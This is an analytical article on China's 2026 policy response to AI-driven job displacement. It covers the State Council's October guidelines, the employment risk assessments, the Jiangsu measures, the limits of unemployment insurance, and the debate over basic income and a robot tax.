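Beijing has decided to keep spreading AI through the economy and to soften the effect on workers, mainly by asking companies and local officials to take care. The most important document is a set of guidelines that the State Council's General Office made public on 23 October 2026. They include plans for new jobs, training, advance notice to workers and early warnings of unemployment, but they give workers no new legal rights and create no new benefit for people who lose their wages.

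### Signs of concern

Sheehan's two small surveys, in which jobs rose from sixth to second among seven AI risks, come closest to measuring how official opinion changed. The participants inform government regulation and company policy, but in a group of about 12, replacing a few people could change the ranking. Sheehan also warns of selection bias and can't be sure the answers reflect deeply held beliefs.

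Official wording changed in the same direction. In 2024, the first version of China's AI Safety and Governance Framework, an official overview of AI risks, had only a vague line about AI changing traditional industries and views on employment. The second version, from September 2025, warned that "the value of labor as a production factor is diminished" and that demand for traditional labour would fall significantly. This warning came five months before the Citrini note and is close to the note's premise.

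The evidence about individual leaders is much weaker. Sheehan heard that He Lifeng, a vice premier who ran the planning agency until 2023, had become personally worried about AI and jobs and had commissioned a study. Sheehan places this "firmly in the realm of rumor" and hasn't heard of any results. Transformer's report of a large study at the planning agency may come from the same rumour, so it doesn't confirm the story.

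If the rumour is true, two agencies have swapped roles. The Cyberspace Administration, which censors the internet, used to regulate technology companies strictly, but Sheehan hears that it became more accommodating after ChatGPT's release. Meanwhile the planning agency, whose main job is economic growth, began to worry about employment.

### From AI Plus to the employment-first plan

The government's first promise about AI and jobs predates AI Plus. Zhou (2024), in *Steps taken for evolving job market*, reports that the Party's Central Committee and the State Council promised in September 2024 to "proactively respond" to the effect of AI and other new technologies on employment. The same policy requires officials who plan major projects to assess how many jobs each would create and what unemployment it might cause.

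The State Council applied this idea to AI in August 2025, in its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (AI Plus). One clause provides for stronger employment risk assessments of AI applications and for officials to steer innovation towards areas that could create more jobs. Sheehan doubts that such steering can do much, because companies develop and buy AI for profit, and employing fewer workers usually raises profits.

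At first he thought the assessments were an empty phrase too. But a couple of months later, a standards group finished a national standard with guidance on assessing how generative AI affects employment. The standard is general and voluntary, but Chinese technology rules often start that way. For example, a regulation first required labels on AI-generated content in autumn 2021, but officials hardly enforced it, and the requirement became precise and binding only in autumn 2025.

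In January 2026, Zhang Yunming called employment pressure from AI "inevitable", and the labour ministry promised a separate document on the subject. The ministry made the promise at a press briefing on 27 January, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China to Unveil Policy to Address AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), and also announced support for key industries and young jobseekers. Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI* links the promise to AI Plus, in which the government had already combined faster adoption with more training and risk assessment. Two months later, Sheehan had still seen nothing concrete.

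The five-year plan for 2026–2030 contains a short commitment to deal with AI's effects on employment, in the same sentence as changes in the "external environment", presumably trade conflicts. When the national parliament met in March, Xi told delegates from Jiangsu, a rich manufacturing province near Shanghai, to work out how to achieve full employment, raise incomes and improve social security. He made the remarks on 5 March, according to the state magazine Banyuetan's *安居乐业共美好* (2026).

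The public message that month was more cheerful. In a March commentary, People's Daily argued that AI was not stealing people's rice bowls and described lifelong learning as "a safety net for workers". Sheehan noted that none of the proposals in this safety net would redistribute money. Another state newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, wrote that "technological anxiety" must be controllable and told online platforms to stop frightening people about being left behind. Calming people could help the economy, since fear of layoffs makes households save more and spend less. But newspaper articles won't get office workers to spend if they are right to expect worse job prospects.

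In June the State Council issued a five-year plan for its employment-first strategy, with AI as one of the main tasks. Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026) describes the AI part as a push for new businesses and for work that people and AI do together. Zhang Ying's *人工智能就业风险审查* (Internet Law Review, 2026) lists two special programmes, one to create jobs with AI and another to help displaced workers change occupation. The plan also has a target of 10 million subsidised training places a year for all kinds of skills, or about one place for every 72 employed people.

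The State Council opens its June plan by naming the mismatch between jobseekers and vacancies as the main problem and promising "guidance" on people's attitudes to choosing a job. If mismatch is the main problem, training and advice are sensible remedies. But if AI reduces the total number of office jobs, retraining mostly affects who gets the remaining ones.

### The October 2026 guidelines

The labour ministry's promised document became a State Council one. The General Office dated the guidelines 16 October and published them a week later, nearly nine months after the ministry's press briefing. They set out 18 tasks in six areas:

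- creating jobs with AI
- introducing AI in ways that protect employment
- training and education
- employment services
- workers' rights and social insurance
- monitoring and responding to unemployment risks

The order of the tasks suggests that growth is Beijing's priority. The first four are about growth, including more AI companies, cheaper AI for small firms and new occupations, and the first begins with a call to carry out AI Plus in depth. Measures to slow displacement come sixth and seventh. Just over 30% of China's larger manufacturers had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua, and the government clearly wants that share to rise.

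The guidelines are not a law or regulation, but Zhang Ying explains that such documents guide government agencies internally, affect where public money goes, and may influence judges. The Chinese wording is consistent with this. Every sentence containing "must" (要) is an instruction to local governments or ministries, while the usual verb for companies is "encourage" (鼓励). The firmest demand on companies is that officials press them to follow existing law on workers' pay, rest and safety.

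| Measure | Who has to act | Does it bind? | New money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous | Nobody named | General instruction | None named |
| Control the pace of AI in labour-intensive industries | Nobody named | General instruction | None named |
| Give workers advance notice and help them change jobs | Companies | No | None named |
| Assess job risks of certain AI projects | Officials who review the projects | Officials only, with no penalty | None named |
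| Train people in AI skills | Local governments, schools, colleges | Officials only | None named |
| Advise displaced workers and pay unemployment benefit | Employment services, insurance fund | Existing entitlements only | None named |
| Monitor AI's effect on jobs and prepare for mass unemployment | Government departments | Officials only | Research grants, no sum given |
| Support AI companies that create jobs | Lenders, state investment funds | Case by case | Loans and investment, no sum given |

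Most of the money therefore goes to companies and research. Displaced workers can expect advice, courses and job offers, along with benefits they were already entitled to.

### Where AI goes first, and how fast

The General Office wants companies to introduce AI first in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill, which fits the argument about an ageing workforce. Some employers do have such jobs. Lou Lingtong, who runs a robotics company in Zhejiang, told the Beijing News that clothing factories constantly need to replace workers who retire or leave. Lou has a commercial interest in saying so, but the shortage of applicants for factory jobs supports his account.

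However, "short of labour" can be read broadly. A factory that pays badly may be unable to find workers even in a city with high unemployment, and robots would let it avoid raising pay. The guidelines contain no test to distinguish this from a real shortage.

The General Office calls for prudence about the "scope, intensity and pace" of AI in labour-intensive industries, to minimise harm to workers. For example, a city could license fewer robotaxis each year or ask a large factory to automate one line at a time. But the best evidence of reduced hiring in China comes from routine office work. Insurance companies aren't usually considered labour-intensive, so these instructions could easily fail to cover one that stops recruiting junior clerks.

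In September, Jiangsu province announced that it would explore a stricter measure, a minimum rate of "human participation" in labour-intensive industries. The Beijing News reports in *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (2026) that the province hasn't published a rate. Jiangsu would have to decide whether to count workers, hours or tasks. Counting workers might lead companies to keep people on with little to do, while counting tasks would require someone to list every task in the factory.

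### A buffer before unemployment

The measure that got the most attention in China is the "unemployment buffer period". The General Office encourages companies that introduce AI on a large scale to warn affected workers in advance and help them move to other work. Economic Daily's *AI时代如何平衡创新和就业* (2026) reported that this was the term's first appearance in a national policy document, although Jiangsu had used it a month earlier.

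Kankanews reported on 10 November that the length of the buffer, pay during it and responsibility for breaches were still undefined. No one had said how much AI counts as "large-scale" either. Since some dismissals already require a month's notice or a month's pay, a one-month buffer might add only help with finding work.

The Beijing News describes a woman named Guo, who translated and checked subtitles for Chinese micro-dramas sold abroad. At first AI produced the translations and she corrected them. Then her employer gave all the work to AI to save money and eliminated her job. Guo negotiated a month to keep working while she looked for another job. Yuchen, who had worked in customer service at JD.com for almost ten years, was luckier. He could tell where the company's chatbot went wrong, and he became an AI trainer who corrects it.

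Advance notice would have helped Guo little without another job to move into. JD.com says it has moved thousands of customer service staff into new roles over the past two years, but few companies are that big. In June it also announced a plan to send 700,000 manual workers in batches to more than 120 vocational colleges to learn robot repair. Zhang Ying writes that robot maintenance is expected to provide only about 10,000 jobs, one for every 70 people trained.

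The buffer also fits badly with the court rulings on dismissal. An employer who announces that AI will replace a department gives its workers much more written evidence for an unlawful dismissal claim than one who blames poor performance or a reorganisation. Zhang Ying sees the same perverse incentive in the rulings and in risk assessments that rely on companies' own reports, because both put honest employers at risk and teach others to leave damaging information out of their records. One solution would be to protect companies from double severance if they give long notice and make a real offer of other work. That would weaken the rulings, but it might help workers such as Guo more than a right they never use.

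### Assessments before a project starts

An employment risk assessment could catch problems earlier than a lawsuit. Under the guidelines, if an AI project in the field of "market access" could cause a large employment shock, officials must assess the job risks during their review. Other departments then have to organise help for the affected workers. For all other AI projects, officials should carry out assessments "in line with actual conditions", which leaves the decision to them.

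"Market access" probably means activities that companies need official permission to enter. Robotaxis are an obvious example, and officials have good reason to check such projects first after the anger in Wuhan. A company that buys an AI agent for its accounts department needs no permission, so nobody would review the purchase. The Beijing News says there is no list of industries and no threshold for a "large" shock.

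Tiantai, a small county in Zhejiang, has already tried something similar. By the end of November 2025, it had assessed the employment effects of 13 major projects. The developer first submits its own assessment, and then the labour bureau examines the number of jobs, how stable they are, and workers' pay and protection. The bureau can also bring in outside experts.

One of the Tiantai projects needed specialists in AI data modelling who were hard to find locally, so the bureau began to look at training. Officials put another project, a platform for managing electricity supply, on hold partly because it would support too few local jobs, which shows that Tiantai's assessments can stop a project, at least temporarily. But neither example shows officials weighing new jobs against existing ones that AI would destroy. A project that added 50 engineers and cut 200 machine operators might look good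 on a form that covers only new jobs.

Zhang Ying considers the assessments the most promising part of the guidelines because reviewers could later make them a real condition for approval. Zhang expects the ministries and provinces to make the softer language binding within one or two years. If the assessments develop as slowly as the labelling rules, which took four years, they would become binding only around 2029. The crisis in Citrini's scenario unfolds in about two years, so even Zhang's faster timetable would leave little time to use the assessments.

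### Early warning and the Jiangsu measures

The last three tasks concern information. Government departments have to share data on AI and employment, build regional and industry models, and run special surveys of how far AI has spread and which jobs it has created or replaced. The General Office also wants new research centres and has added AI to the risks covered by existing plans against mass unemployment.

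The surveys may be the most useful task, because they could give economists the company data they now lack, if the government publishes the results. In the guidelines, the government promises to collect the data but doesn't promise to publish them.

A warning system built to detect mass layoffs would miss hiring freezes. Bao Chunlei, a researcher at the labour ministry's academy, also mentioned such freezes to the Beijing News. Jiangsu wants to add data on industrial electricity use and wage payments. A factory closure would quickly show up in both, but an office that recruits five graduates instead of ten would use as much electricity as before, and its wage bill would fall only slowly.

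Jiangsu has gone further than the central government in setting numbers. According to Xinhua Daily's *江苏端出高质量就业“大礼包”* (2026), the province's September measures include:

- 200,000 new posts a year for graduates, created through government policy
- 3 million subsidised training places by 2030, a million of them in AI
- 5,000 new public-service posts a year for people who struggle to find work
- a steady increase in the share of graduates among new staff at state-owned companies

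The graduate posts matter most because AI and dismissal rules both tend to keep new graduates from being hired. The number is a target for creating posts and doesn't show how many would have existed anyway.

After the national guidelines came out, Jiangsu issued a five-year employment plan, dated 22 November and published on 5 December. It adds employment to the assessments officials already carry out to predict social unrest. Officials must also be cautious about any policy that would clearly reduce employment, and should consider how many people an investment project will employ. This could have more effect than a voluntary buffer, because Chinese officials take the risk of unrest very seriously. It also confirms that fear of instability is a large part of the motive.

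Banyuetan is a state magazine, and its examples from the province are all success stories. An assembly worker named Liu took evening classes in adjusting robots and moved to equipment maintenance, for nearly 20% more pay. In the city of Suqian, a full-time mother earns over 7,000 yuan a month by wearing recording equipment while she does her housework. Robot companies use the recordings as training data, but they may stop needing her if the robots learn to do housework.

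### Who would replace the lost wages?

Citrini's spiral depends on displaced workers spending less because they have lost their wages. Preventing this requires replacing their income, through either a new job or a benefit. Most of the Chinese measures could help them find new jobs. The only benefit in the guidelines is unemployment insurance, which the General Office wants the insurance fund to pay promptly and in full to eligible people.

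To qualify for unemployment insurance, a person must have contributed for at least a year, have lost their job involuntarily, and be registered as unemployed and looking for work. Graduates who have never had a job can't qualify, so the insurance wasn't designed to cover the income they lose when a company uses AI to avoid hiring them.

The unemployment insurance fund also pays employers. Xinhua reported in July that the labour ministry and three other departments had extended a scheme that refunds part of the contributions made by companies with few or no layoffs in the previous year. Large firms can get back up to 30% of their contributions and smaller ones up to 60%. An employer who hires a recent graduate or a registered jobless person aged 16 to 24 can receive up to 1,500 yuan. The maximum covers about nine days' pay on a salary of 5,000 yuan a month, which is unlikely to change an employer's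 decision about whether to use AI instead.

The fund is tiny compared with the shock in Citrini's scenario. At its pace in early 2026, it would pay out about 210 billion yuan a year, including money for employers and training. Even if all of it went to laid-off workers, it would replace less than 3% of the wages from the 70 million jobs Citi considers at risk.

In the guidelines, the General Office also encourages gig workers to join the pension scheme for urban employees and wants to extend trials of injury insurance, which cover more than 4.9 million people in Jiangsu. These measures help a courier who has an accident or grows old, but they pay nothing if he loses his work to a delivery robot.

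The title of one task is about improving "income distribution", but its details are mostly about rewarding AI specialists and skilled workers, who are least likely to need help. The General Office comes closest to redistribution when it calls for using the "dividends" of AI to protect employment and improve people's lives, but it doesn't say who would collect the dividends or who would receive them. The tasks also include research on how AI affects income distribution, so the government may not have decided yet.

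### Welfarism and the alternatives

Xi publicly opposed welfarism before officials began worrying about AI. In a 2021 speech and a 2022 article in the Party journal Seeking Truth, he warned China to "steer clear of the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". He criticised Latin American governments for creating a group of lazy people with unearned incomes. Sheehan thinks Xi could still change his mind, because part of Xi's objection is that governments promise more than they can afford.

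That part is hard to dismiss in an ageing country with a large deficit. The argument about idleness fits AI less well, because it assumes that jobs are available and that generous benefits would stop people from taking them. Someone who has applied for dozens of office jobs without a reply doesn't lack motivation. Benefits could even help them find suitable work by paying for time to retrain, when they might otherwise have to start delivering food the next week.

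Cai Fang, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the state to do more. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, he recommends better social welfare and reform of the hukou system, both of which he considers necessary because he sees disruption as inevitable. According to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), he considers the size of the effect highly uncertain and says the institutions should be ready before it arrives. He has also argued for a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

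A basic income reaches people whom unemployment insurance misses, including graduates, couriers and villagers, and nobody has to prove that AI took their job. But paying 1,000 yuan a month to each of China's 1.4 billion people would cost 16.8 trillion yuan a year, or 12% of GDP. This is more than China now spends on all public social programmes and more than twice the government's 2025 deficit. The government could afford a smaller payment, but it wouldn't replace a wage.

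Temporary support for displaced workers is much cheaper. For example, the government could pay each of them 3,000 yuan a month for a year. If 70 million people lost their jobs over twenty years, the scheme would cost 126 billion yuan a year, less than 0.1% of GDP. If they lost them over two years, it would cost 1.26 trillion yuan a year, or 0.9%. Each person would receive only about a third of the average wage at larger firms, but would probably spend nearly all of it.

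Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the speech technology company iFlytek, has proposed unemployment insurance for people displaced by AI. Other Chinese experts have called for something similar since the guidelines came out. In *有效减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), published in China Education Daily, a Renmin University professor recommends special unemployment protection and income support for people changing occupations. The professor warns that uncontrolled replacement of workers would cause more unemployment than society could bear, which would create huge resistance to AI. Liu Enzhi of Tsinghua University, quoted by Yicai Global, wants a basic safety net that gives workers a stable income during the transition.

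Insurance specifically for job losses caused by AI has an obvious flaw, because officials would have to decide which losses qualify. Wu Qiong, the analyst who automated her own reports at a struggling company, might or might not be covered. A colleague dismissed because of falling sales would get less, even if he needed the money just as much. Raising ordinary unemployment benefits and letting more people claim them would be simpler. But a special AI scheme would be easier to defend politically, because the government could present it as part of its technology policy rather than as welfarism.

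A robot tax, which Shan Zhiguang mentioned in 2025, could pay for such a scheme. It follows the same logic as the court rulings. Zhang Ying makes the general economic argument that an employer who dismisses a worker leaves others to pay for retraining and lost insurance contributions, and should therefore pay these costs itself. If a company saves 12,700 yuan a month by replacing one employee, a tax of about 24% on the first year's savings would pay for twelve months of support at 3,000 yuan a month.

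The usual criticism of a robot tax is that nobody can define what to tax. A welding arm is clearly a robot, but accounting software and better conveyor belts also replace people. A tax on dismissals would be easier to administer, but companies could avoid it by not hiring. It would also slow investment that makes workers more productive. Wei Qijia, a researcher at the planning agency's National Information Center, would limit only unnecessary displacement that brings society no matching benefit. The music platforms' song sorters would be a good example, but a tax inspector could hardly have predicted that AI wouldn't take over their work.

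A higher general tax on company profits would avoid the problem of definition and also reach companies that use AI to hire fewer people. But it would be just as unwelcome to a government that wants its companies to invest in AI faster than their American rivals.
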